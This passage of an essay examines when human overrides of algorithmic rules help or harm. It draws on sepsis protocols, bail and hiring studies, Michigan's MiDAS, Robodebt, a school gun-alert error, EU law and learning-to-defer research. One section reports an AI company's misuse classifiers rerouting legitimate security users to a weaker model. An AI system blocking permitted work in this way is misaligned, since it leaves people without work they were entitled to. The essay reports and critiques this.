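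A sepsis protocol can cause either kind of delay, depending on its default. If staff must give the full dose until a doctor records an exception, a patient who cannot tolerate the fluid keeps receiving it while the nurse looks for the doctor. If the infusion cannot start until a doctor confirms that no exception applies, a patient in shock waits for fluid. Hart's patient avoided the first delay only because Hart refused to give the fluid and a doctor happened to be nearby.

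## When do people who overrule a rule do better than the rule?

Hart's refusal resembles an example from the American psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. A formula predicts that a certain man will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that the man has just broken his leg. The observer should ignore the formula, which does not account for broken legs because they are too rare to have affected the data behind it.

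Meehl nevertheless thought that people should seldom overrule formulas. A broken leg is an exceptionally good reason to do so because anyone can verify it, it nearly settles the question by itself, and nobody needs a theory of the man's personality to see why. Clinicians' reasons for setting a formula aside are usually weaker, such as an impression that a patient is more motivated than the test results suggest. In a 1989 article in *Science*, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed the few studies in which clinicians saw a formula's conclusion and could overrule it. The clinicians overruled it too often. They made more wrong changes than right ones, so they would have been more accurate if they had always followed the formula. The three psychologists thought that clinicians who overruled it more sparingly might beat it, but nobody had tested this properly.

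Another psychologist, Gordon Allport, objected in the 1940s to applying group statistics to individuals at all. He argued that even if 80 percent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent does not necessarily have an 80 percent chance of reoffending. Allport was right that an individual can differ from the group, but clinicians' judgments about individuals also have a track record, so researchers can compare how often clinical judgment and statistical prediction are right.

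In 2000, William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies from medicine and psychology that compared clinicians with formulas and other fixed rules. On average, the rules were about 10 percent more accurate. Depending on the analysis, the rules were clearly better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies and the clinicians in 6 to 16 percent, with little difference in the rest. The rules kept their advantage over more experienced clinicians, and clinicians did relatively worse when they had interview material.

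These studies mostly compared clinicians with a formula, but a hospital has to choose between a formula alone and a formula that staff can overrule. They also compared predictions, and even a perfect prediction of sepsis would not determine who should get the fluid.

### Managers and judges who overruled the score

The best-known evidence against discretion comes from hiring. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to simple jobs, similar to data entry or call centre work. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they preferred. Half of all workers left within 99 days, so the researchers judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. Introducing the test lengthened the average stay by about a quarter.

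Managers who overruled a hiring test more often hired people who left sooner. Among 445 managers, an override rate one standard deviation higher went with stays about 6 percent shorter, even when the researchers compared managers at the same location with similar applicants. Managers can overrule a test because they learned something useful in the interview, or because they are biased or mistaken. The shorter stays suggest that useful knowledge was not the main reason, since it should have led to hires who stayed longer.

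The data did not include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would wrongly appear to have overruled the test. But the result held when the researchers looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs. They also followed applicants whom a manager had passed over and then hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed roughly 14 percent longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows 12 percent longer. Passed-over greens stayed only 4 percent longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance. Hoffman and colleagues also found no sign that managers who often overruled the test made up for shorter stays by hiring more productive workers.

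This is good evidence that these managers overruled the test too often, but not that they should never have overruled it. A manager who did so only for the equivalent of a broken leg might have done better than the test. The researchers warn that private impressions may be worth more in complex jobs.

Courts are a harder test, because judges have more at stake and more reasons to disagree with a score. Kentucky has used scores since 1976 to estimate whether defendants will miss court or commit a crime before trial. In June 2011, its legislature recommended that judges not require money bail from defendants with low or moderate scores. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), full compliance would have raised the release rate among these defendants by 37 percentage points. It actually rose by 4 points, from 63 to 67 percent.

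Judges changed their behaviour more in some parts of the state than in others. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that before the reform, Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores were about equally likely to avoid money bail. The recommendation raised that likelihood by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. Most of this difference arose because judges who saw more Black defendants followed the recommendation less often. Much less of it came from individual judges treating the two groups differently. Across all defendants, the gap in money-free bail was 9.3 points. A gap of 3.3 points would have remained even if the recommendation had decided every case, because Black defendants had somewhat higher scores on average.

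Removing discretion would therefore have made bail in Kentucky more equal, but this is not true everywhere. Virginia gave judges risk scores for sentencing and advised them to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found no change in racial gaps statewide, although the gaps grew in the courts that the scores influenced most. Judges in those courts were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores. But the researchers' simulations suggest that full compliance might also have widened racial gaps slightly.

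An override can also look like a mistake when the person making it has a goal that the rule leaves out, as the Virginia judges may have had. They were often lenient towards young defendants, whom the score rated as high-risk because young people reoffend more. Judges have long given the young lighter sentences because they consider them less to blame. These overrides would count as errors in an audit that measured only reoffending, but the judges may have predicted reoffending well and also taken blame into account. Stevenson and Doleac report in the 2024 version of their study that the scores brought no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in imprisonment. Strict adherence to the scores would have put fewer people in prison but lengthened sentences for the young.

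### When the inputs are wrong

People do better than the rule when its data are wrong and they can see the correct data. The clearest case is an accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Since August 2016, staff who answer the county's child-abuse hotline have seen a score from 1 to 20 when they decide whether to send a social worker to investigate. If the predicted risk that the authorities will have to remove a child from home is high enough, the software labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to drop it.

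After the launch, the county discovered that a fault had fed the model wrong inputs, often zeros for families that had a history. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Staff investigated 66 percent of all cases with the mandatory label, but only 57 percent of those labeled by mistake.

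Staff were better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose true score was higher and about 30 percent of the others. Their suspicions were usually sound, since more than half of the investigations into underrated cases led to services for the family, compared with 15 percent of the other investigations. Staff mostly did not notice when a score was too high unless it was in the top band. This may be because a caller's description of a child in danger is easier to notice than the absence of danger.

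The mandatory label still strongly influenced staff, who investigated most of the cases that had it by mistake. Not every such investigation was wasted, because many of the scores were only slightly off and a family just below the cutoff may also need a visit. The study uses the corrected score as its standard of truth, not what was really happening in the home. Even so, staff corrected for part of the fault without any warning of it.

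De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute this mainly to the information staff had. Staff heard the call and could open the family's records, which were correct even when the model's copy contained errors. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. Staff who start work after a model arrives may never acquire that skill, but the study could not test this.

*A Pilot Study Assessing a Closed-Loop System for Goal-Directed Fluid Therapy* (Gricourt, Prin Derre and colleagues, 2022) found a similar pattern in France. It tested software that reads a patient's blood pressure and heart output during abdominal surgery, predicts whether more fluid will help, and controls the pump. The software gives 100 millilitres at a time, about a twentieth of the fixed fluid dose for a 70-kilogram adult, and checks the response. In the trial, an anaesthetist had to approve each dose. The researchers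 set four grounds for refusal in advance: invalid readings of how full the circulation was, a poor signal from the artery, no sign that the patient lacked fluid, or a fault in the device.

The software proposed 205 doses for 19 patients, and the anaesthetists accepted 165 of them, or 80 percent. They attributed 26 of the 40 refusals to invalid input data, for example because the heartbeat had become irregular during the operation or the surgery was disturbing the monitor. In the other 14 cases, they accepted the readings but thought the patient did not need fluid. The researchers knew that irregular heartbeats were an exception and had excluded patients who already had them, but this screening could not identify patients whose heartbeats would become irregular during surgery.

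An independent committee stopped the trial early because the anaesthetists had accepted fewer than 95 percent of the proposed doses in 8 of the 19 patients. This standard was strict, since the typical patient had nine proposed doses and a single refusal was enough to fail. The trial recorded whether the anaesthetists agreed with the software but did not test whether their refusals were right. The 26 refusals over bad data are easier to defend than the other 14, because a prediction from a false reading has little value even if the software is better than the anaesthetist at judging when to give fluid. Gricourt and colleagues concluded that anaesthetists should stop such a system when its readings are invalid or the risk of fluid overload is too high, but need not check every dose.

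### Do experts know something the model does not?

A person can improve on a correct score only by having information the score lacks or by using the same information better. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang tested this with bail judges in a large city in the eastern United States (*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, 2023). The judges saw an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain each defendant and overruled it in 18 percent of cases.

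The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because a judge who releases fewer people will have fewer released defendants get into trouble without being any better at predicting who will. If a judge released 80 percent of defendants, the researchers estimated what would have happened if the court had released the 80 percent with the lowest scores. Some of those people had stayed in jail, so the researchers had to estimate how they would have behaved. Because the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, they could use the records of lenient judges to estimate this for the people whom stricter judges detained.

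Ten percent of the judges beat the algorithm when they overruled it, and the other 90 percent did worse. On average, overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Nearly 70 percent of the judges did no better than if they had chosen at random which recommendations to overrule.

Good and weak judges had similar experience and overruled the algorithm about equally often, for defendants who looked similar in the data. To find out what set the judges apart, the researchers built a second algorithm that imitated their decisions using only the data available to the first. The good judges did better than their imitation, so they must have drawn on something outside those data. The weak judges did worse than theirs, so whatever else they considered made their decisions worse. In a survey, the good judges put more weight on mental health,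 drug use and money when setting bail, while the weak judges put more on demographic factors such as race. Weak judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had committed a violent crime on release.

A hospital should not assume that 90 percent of its nurses would do as badly as these judges. The judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, so they had little chance to notice anything about the person. A nurse who has spent ten minutes with a patient has seen things that aren't in any report.

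In a 2023 paper, *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Rohan Alur and colleagues tested whether emergency doctors use information that a standard risk score leaves out. Among patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel whom the score did not distinguish, the doctors' decisions to admit or discharge still predicted how the patients fared. The doctors apparently knew something that the score did not include, although the score was arguably more accurate overall. An expert can therefore be less accurate than a model on average and still have information that would improve the model's predictions. This is a reason to look for ways to use that information without giving the expert the whole decision.

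Other research on doctors is mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a study of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, in which measurable differences between patients did not justify most departures from the treatment guidelines. Another study found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do. That may reflect expertise, but doctors could also be overconfident about their own families.

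### How good an override has to be

Even people who spot most exceptions to a rule can do more harm than good by overriding it, because exceptions are usually a small minority of cases. In an invented example, a hospital's protocol flags 1,000 patients, and the standard treatment is wrong for 50 of them. Staff correctly override the protocol for 80 percent of these exceptions, or 40 patients. They also wrongly stop the treatment for 5 percent of the other 950 patients, which gives 47.5 bad overrides, more than the number of good ones. Overriding does more good than harm only if the average good override helps more than 47.5 / 40, or about 1.2, times as much as the average bad one harms.

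If e is the share of exceptions, c the share of them that staff catch, and w the share of other cases that staff wrongly stop, the break-even ratio is

w(1 − e) / (ce).

The table shows how it changes, again with invented numbers.

| Exceptions per 1,000 flags | Exceptions caught | Other cases wrongly stopped | Rescues | Errors | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 5% | 40 | 47.5 | 1.19 |
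| 50 | 100% | 5% | 50 | 47.5 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 80% | 4% | 40 | 38 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 80% | 5% | 8 | 49.5 | 6.19 |
| 200 | 80% | 5% | 160 | 40 | 0.25 |

Catching every exception improves the ratio exactly as much as reducing wrongful stops from 5 to 4 percent. Training staff to be more suspicious of the protocol could easily make matters worse if they catch a few more exceptions but stop many more correct treatments. The rarity of exceptions matters even more. When only 10 patients in 1,000 are exceptions, the same skill is worth using only if a rescue does more than six times as much good as an error does harm. The same arithmetic explains Meehl's distrust and the large number of false sepsis alerts. An override works like a second flag, and in the first row of the table 40 out of 87.5 overrides are correct, a positive predictive value of 46 percent.

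The harm from a wrong override depends on what the override does. A nurse who doubts the fluid and wrongly cancels it could leave a patient in shock without treatment for hours. If the nurse instead pauses it and a doctor arrives in five minutes, a mistake delays treatment by only those five minutes. The same staff could then do much more good than harm without being any more skilled.

### What separates good overrides from bad ones

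The most important condition is private information, meaning something relevant that the person knows and the model doesn't. The hotline staff had the correct records, and the anaesthetists could see that surgery was disturbing the monitor. But people often don't know what a model has already taken into account. For example, a nurse might halve the fluid dose for a patient with kidney failure, unaware that the protocol has already halved it for that reason. The nurse's information is true and relevant but not private, and the patient may get too little fluid.

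Quick feedback should also help, because people can't learn which hunches to trust unless they find out how those hunches turned out. Daniel Kahneman, who distrusted expert intuition, and Gary Klein, who admired it, agreed in a 2009 paper that it is reliable only where events follow regular patterns and people have had long practice with good feedback. The hiring managers had little of either. They generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they could easily repeat their mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues suggest telling managers how their hires turned out, but did not test whether this helps.

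Feedback can also mislead when it covers only one kind of mistake. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, points out that a judge's error is visible when a released defendant commits a crime, but not when a detained defendant would have behaved well. Judges who learn from such feedback will tend to become too harsh. Similarly, a nurse who holds back fluid will soon hear about it if the patient's blood pressure collapses. But if the patient gets the fluid and needs a ventilator that night on another ward, the emergency staff may never find out, or may attribute it to the sepsis.

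Even anaesthetists, who see a patient's response within minutes, get limited feedback on the fluid they give. Gricourt's team cites evidence that doctors correctly predict whether a patient will respond to fluid only about half the time. It also notes that operating teams rarely measure the heart's output, so an anaesthetist often can't tell whether the last dose worked.

The third condition is that the person gives a specific reason, and the evidence for it is mostly indirect. In the bail study, the court officers who prepared the reports noted concerns that the algorithm ignored, such as a threat to a witness, in about 10 percent of cases. These notes helped predict misconduct, but the weaker judges gave them too little weight and gave too much to facts such as an out-of-state address. A fact that someone names may be irrelevant, but others can check later whether cases with that fact turned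 out differently, which they can't do for "I had a bad feeling about him". Requiring people to name a fact might also discourage overrides based only on a feeling, though the trials of prescribing alerts suggest that people soon learn to type whatever lets them continue.

A person can have a specific, true reason to overrule a model, based on information the model lacks, and still not know what to do next. The dialysis catheter was a good reason for Hart to stop and call a doctor, but Hart could not tell from it whether the right amount of fluid was one litre, half a litre or none.

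## What has happened where flags trigger actions outside hospitals?

In Hart's account, the nurse who noticed the exception was also the one who would have started the fluid. Outside hospitals, noticing and acting are often done by different people, or split between a person and a computer that runs overnight. This section compares cases in which two governments accused people of owing money, police handcuffed a schoolboy, and an AI company switched customers to a weaker model.

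| Case | What raised the flag | What followed by default | Who could stop it | How errors surfaced | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan unemployment fraud, 2013–2015 | A mismatch between reported wages and benefits | A questionnaire, a fraud finding, a penalty and seizure of refunds or wages | Agency staff, or the claimant by appealing | Staff warnings, lawsuits and a federal review | $20.8 million in refunds and a $20 million settlement |
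| Robodebt, Australia, 2015–2019 | Yearly income averaged over fortnights | A demand for an explanation, then a debt and its recovery | The recipient, by proving what they had earned | Tribunal rulings, a class action and a Royal Commission | More than A$2.4 billion for the government |
| Baltimore County school, October 2025 | Camera software that mistook a crisp packet for a gun | An alert to security reviewers and school staff | The reviewers, the principal or the police | Officers searched the boy and found no gun | A 16-year-old in handcuffs |
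| OpenAI's cyber-misuse monitors, 2026 | A classifier that reads users' requests | Rerouting to a less capable model | The user, by proving their identity | Complaints from users | Interrupted work |

### How silence became a debt

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a computer system called MiDAS to compare the wages employers reported with the benefits people claimed. When the two did not match, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, claimants had 10 days to answer online or 14 by post, and MiDAS treated a missing answer as proof that they had lied on purpose. It also found fraud if they ticked certain boxes, even when they had indicated that the error was not deliberate. MiDAS could not judge intent, which separates fraud from an honest mistake.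 After finding fraud, it added a penalty of two to four times the overpayment. If the claimant neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, the agency took tax refunds and then wages.

Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the people who sued, did not answer a questionnaire that appeared in her online account in 2014, almost a year after her benefits had ended. In 2015 the agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380. The software was not the only cause, since an examiner had opened her case by hand and she admitted deleting some of the agency's emails. But an unanswered questionnaire is weak evidence of fraud when the person no longer has a reason to check the account.

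Australia's Robodebt scheme also assigned debts to people who did not respond, though it used a simple calculation rather than a learned model. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) explains that the government took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period, and compared the fortnightly average with what the person had reported while on benefits. If the person did not explain the difference, the government treated them as owing a debt, which it could recover from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

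In an invented example, a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and truthfully reports no income during 13 fortnights on benefits. Averaging spreads her $26,000 over all 26 fortnights, so she seems to have earned $1,000 in each fortnight for which she claimed. Her tax record and her reports are both correct, but the calculation produces a false debt.

Michigan's unemployment agency also spread earnings over time when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied details. When the agency reviewed its fraud determinations, it found cases in which people had not earned the reported wages in the weeks for which they claimed benefits (State of Michigan, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017).

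Michigan more often made a different error. In most of the findings that the review reversed, the person had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. The flag was right about the overpayment, but the penalty was the wrong action. In Robodebt, the rule itself was unsound. The Australian government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts that rested only on averaging.

Michigan's review also gives a rough idea of how much a human step helped. The agency reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44 percent of the 22,589 it had passed to an investigator. (The better-known error rate of 93 percent, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported, comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases.) Investigators may have received different kinds of cases, so the gap does not measure the value of human judgment. Still, 44 percent is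 a high error rate for a process that included a person. The court record suggests this was partly because staff who decided cases by hand applied the same "logic trees", the agency's coded rules, which required a fraud finding whenever a claimant failed to reply.

A consulting firm had advised the agency to have an examiner review each of the system's recommended decisions. Under its plan, examiners would have needed a manager's approval only if they disagreed with the computer. The firm also wanted to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the penalty too harsh, though some of that reluctance may have been good judgment.

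### Corrections that never reached the part that acted

In December 2014, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910, and he protested on its website before the deadline. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), the protest went to the state's hearing office, which sent it back to the agency. In June 2015, while one part of the agency had his protest and no one had ruled on it, another part took his tax refund to collect the debt. Three months later the agency concluded that he had been entitled to his benefits all along, and it then returned the money.

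Kristen Mendyk had moved, and from the end of 2014 several of the agency's letters to her came back as undeliverable. The agency kept collecting from her until July 2016 and took $5,984 in all. Mendyk accepted that she had misreported her wages. She called it a mistake but later admitted fraud in a court settlement, so the finding may have been right. Even so, the agency overlooked the returned letters, which were a good reason to ask whether she had ever seen the questionnaire.

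Staff who dealt with the public could do little about such cases. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan later noted that the head of the unit that collected overpayments had no power to halt collection. When people called her unit about an appeal, her staff told them to hang up and dial another number, because the agency did not transfer calls between its toll-free lines. The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after staff warned the director that the system was finding fraud too often. Another official, a lawyer, testified that he had recommended against the fraud rules earlier and that nobody had acted on his advice.

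The Royal Commission found that an Australian tribunal had rejected income averaging in 424 cases, according to a minister in the government that came to power after Robodebt, quoted in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. Each ruling settled one person's debt, but the calculation stayed the same for everyone else because the coded rules remained in place until someone changed them, as the Royal Commission put it in a passage quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

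The Canberra Times quotes the Royal Commission's finding that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in" the tribunal's rulings. The rulings also stayed out of public view, because the government did not appeal to the tribunal's second tier, which would have made the cases public. The manager of the department's appeals branch told the commission that she had not read a key 2017 ruling against the scheme, and that nobody could read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year (The New Daily (2023)).

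Better communication alone would not have fixed Robodebt, because officials can ignore a warning that reaches them, especially when acting on it would mean giving up large savings. Government lawyers warned in late 2014 that averaging income might not comply with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and wrongly said that the way income was assessed would not change. The government expected the wider package to save A$1.7 billion.

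On the evening of 20 October 2025, camera software from Omnilert flagged a 16-year-old sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He had been eating crisps, and the software mistook the crumpled packet for a gun. The principal's letter to families describes what happened next. The school district's security staff reviewed the alert, saw no weapon and cancelled it. The principal, who according to press reports had not realised the alert had been cancelled, contacted the school's police officer, who called the local precinct for support. Officers arrived, handcuffed the boy and searched him.

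Omnilert and the school superintendent both maintained that the system had worked as intended, since it is meant to have people check what the software finds. That fairly describes the software and the reviewers, who were quick and correct. But the alert had also gone to someone else who could act on it, and the cancellation did not stop the response she had begun. No rule or software sent the police automatically, but the boy was still handcuffed because the cancellation had less effect than the alert.

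In the sepsis cases, objections are raised at the bedside, where the treatment is given. A hospital can still lose an exception in the same way, for example if a doctor cancels fluids in the record while a nurse is already giving them on a spoken instruction.

### Appeals after the action

Appeals help only people who learn about the decision, understand it and act in time, so a low appeal rate doesn't show that the decisions were accurate. In Michigan, people appealed about 7 percent of the fraud cases (4,955, compared with 62,784 that were not appealed). When the agency reviewed the cases that were not appealed, it reversed about 70 percent of them.

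Compensation was even harder to get. The State of Michigan (2022) announced a $20 million settlement, but an earlier ruling on filing deadlines had limited the case to people from whom the state first took money on or after 9 March 2015. Someone whose wages the agency first seized in 2014 could get a refund but no share of the settlement. The agency's review covered fraud allegations against 49,910 people, but only about 3,000 people qualified for the settlement, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

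Robodebt was much larger. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million. It later refunded or cancelled the debts and paid A$112 million under a first settlement. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. Under the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), people had to register by 6 March 2026 or lose any claim, though the court later accepted registrations up to 15 May. The New Daily (2026) reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share the compensation.

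People the government collected money from can receive A$1,750 without giving evidence. Those who never paid must show that the debt caused them a loss to receive A$1,000. Anyone who wants more must submit an individual claim, and Services Australia expects those payments to start in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended (*New robodebt class action settlement*). The judge also noted many documented deaths connected to the debts and said no sum of money could be adequate.

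Joel Townsend, director of Monash University's law clinics, told the Law Society Journal that the scheme had shifted the burden of proving whether a debt existed onto benefit recipients. The settlement procedure's deadlines and evidence requirements leave part of that burden with them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agency generally not start or continue recovery while someone disputes a debt. That rule would have protected Bauserman's refund in Michigan.

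AI companies make similar decisions about their own users, with lower stakes. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it considered capable enough to help with serious cyberattacks. Automated classifiers looked for signs of such misuse and sent suspicious requests to an older, less capable model. OpenAI acknowledged that it is hard to tell attackers from defenders by their requests. Someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in code may want to fix them or exploit them, so a classifier that correctly identifies a request as related to hacking can still send a legitimate user to the weaker model.

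OpenAI's remedy was a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Individuals could verify their identity on a web page, and companies could request access for whole teams. In April OpenAI added higher tiers, with a more permissive model for vetted defenders. One advantage over an appeal is that security researchers can register before the classifier interrupts their work. But the burden of proof is still on the user, and someone who does not know that a classifier has switched the model may conclude that the model is poor. Identity is also only indirect evidence of purpose. The check may make misuse easier to trace, but a verified user can still attack a system.

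### When producing a score is itself the decision

Organisations often answer complaints about automation by saying that a person made the final decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union examined that defence in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA told her the score and the general method, but not the weight of each factor. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

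The legal question depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, permitted by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side, and contest the result.

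In December 2023 the court ruled that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all consumer loan applications. The European judges also worried that if only the lender's step counted as a decision, the agency would escape the rule because it did not lend, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated. In a 2025 case about another credit agency, the court added that people are entitled to an explanation they can understand of how an automated decision used their data, and that a formula alone is not enough.

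Under the ruling, a score's practical influence matters more than whether a person signs off. A Michigan investigator who had to find fraud whenever a questionnaire went unanswered would be a weak defence by this reasoning, although European law did not apply there. The court set no percentage at which reliance on a score becomes strong. The ruling concerned credit and contracts, so it is also unclear whether it would cover a sepsis score that staff nearly always follow.

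### What the EU AI Act requires of human oversight

The EU's AI Act regulates the design and use of what it calls high-risk systems. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) sets out the Act's main technical duties, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Article 14 requires providers to design a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output in any particular case, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority; the head of Michigan's collections unit lacked the authority.

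The Act does not generally require a person to approve each decision. One exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera to a database, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. In *Machine Learning in the Wild*, Arshid, Bifolco and colleagues (2026) interpret the Act more strictly, as requiring a human in the loop for high-risk uses. They examined 173 open-source projects in fields such as health care, finance and autonomous driving, and found 45 in which a model's output drove decisions. In 36 of those, the code contained no human step. That count is on the high side, because it includes projects that only make recommendations, and whoever installs the software could add a human check. Still, it suggests that developers who publish such code often leave oversight to somebody else.

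The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2027 for AI built into products that already need safety approval. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. The listed uses include credit scoring, decisions about public benefits, and the triage of emergency patients. Sepsis software that needs outside approval as a medical device would come under the 2028 date. The right to an explanation in Article 86 covers most of the listed uses but not medical devices as such.

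The AI Act would probably not have covered Robodebt or Michigan's fraud rules. Its definition of an AI system is meant to leave out software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, and both schemes seem to fit that description. A hospital protocol that starts when a nurse counts two abnormal signs would also fall outside the Act, even if it led to the same fluid order as a learned model. Article 22 of the privacy law has no such limit, since it applies to automated processing of any kind.

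### Where the comparison with sepsis fails

The largest difference from hospitals is how much harm a delay does. A patient in septic shock can die while staff wait for a second opinion, whereas a government that waited 30 days to collect a $1,000 debt would lose about $4, at 5 percent annual interest. A delay like that would have given an official time to read Bauserman's protest before the state took his refund. Neither Michigan nor Australia had an emergency that justified acting first and checking later, so their failures are not a reason to make nurses wait for approval before starting treatment.

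The two kinds of action also serve different people. Septic patients usually benefit when a correct flag leads to treatment, so clinicians have some reason to treat when they are in doubt. A person who receives a correct debt notice gains nothing from it, while the agency gains money. Michigan's unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and auditors had criticised it for missing overpayments. A hospital with a poor SEP-1 score also faces financial pressure, but its staff can see the patient whom the treatment might hurt.

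The gun alert is more like a sepsis alert than either debt scheme is. If the boy had been armed, a delay of a few minutes could have led to deaths, and a school cannot hold every alert until it is certain. But sending armed officers to a teenager holding a crisp packet can also get someone killed. With deaths possible either way, a longer review is not clearly better. In Baltimore County, it would have been enough for the principal to know what the reviewers already knew.

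## Can the model itself recognise the exceptions?

Staff who could have stopped a wrong action often lacked the time, authority or facts to do so, so engineers have tried to build some of that judgment into the software. A model can refer doubtful cases to a person, use more of the record, or choose the dose itself instead of following a fixed protocol. A septic patient whose dialysis catheter is visible at the bedside but missing from the record is a hard test for all three approaches, and Hart's patient may have been such a case.

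### When a model should hand over a case

A model that declines to answer is said to abstain. C. K. Chow published the basic rule for when to abstain in 1970. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives the general form, in which handing over a case carries a fixed loss c and the model should abstain whenever its expected loss from answering is at least c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) applies the rule to yes-or-no questions, with c as a fraction of the loss from a mistake. When c is 0.2, the model answers yes if the probability of yes is above 80 percent, answers no if it is below 20 percent, and hands over everything in between. The model answers yes at both 88 and 96 percent, so its probabilities need to be precise only near the two boundaries.

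Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every handover, as if the person receiving the cases were equally good at all of them. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that is unreliable at detecting melanomas without pigment. Chow's rule would pass these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the patient is better off with the model's answer. The paper proposes "learning to defer", in which the model also takes account of how well the person is likely to do when deciding whether to defer, which means handing over a case instead of acting on it.

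Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that if all mistakes are equally bad and review is free, the model should defer whenever the person is at least as likely to be right. Reviews take time, so a hospital would add their cost and defer when

model's expected loss > person's expected loss + cost of review.

In this invented example, a mistake costs 100 points and a review costs 4.

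| Kind of case | Model's error rate | Doctor's error rate | Loss if the model decides | Loss if the doctor decides | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confused patient without fever | 15% | 5% | 15 | 9 | Defer |
| Disease rare enough to puzzle both | 15% | 14% | 15 | 18 | Model decides |
| Typical pneumonia | 5% | 2% | 5 | 6 | Model decides |

With a fixed penalty of 10 points per handover, Chow's rule would also pass cases of the rare disease to the doctor, although the doctor is barely better at them than the model.

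Mozannar and Sontag train the model together with the rule for when it defers to a person, so that the model can concentrate on cases people handle badly. The evidence that this helps comes mostly from artificial tests. Mozannar and Sontag used simulated experts in their chest X-ray experiment, and Madras and colleagues used partly synthetic data because real decisions were hard to obtain and evaluate.

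Both papers allow for a person who has information the model lacks, which seems to fit the catheter case. A model can learn from past decisions that doctors do better than it does on a certain kind of record, even if the data don't show why. But the deferral rule can use only the record, so it has to treat patients with identical records the same way.

Suppose 100 septic patients have records that look alike, but two of them have an unrecorded dialysis catheter, and the full dose is wrong for those two. With the same invented penalties, giving everyone the dose adds up to 200 points, while a bedside review of all 100 adds up to 400, even if the reviewers make no mistakes. The software therefore gives everyone the dose. If the penalty for each wrong dose is 300 points instead, the total for giving everyone the dose rises to 600, and the software defers all 100 patients. Because the records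 look alike, no choice of penalties makes it defer only the two with catheters.

### Uncertainty about the treatment

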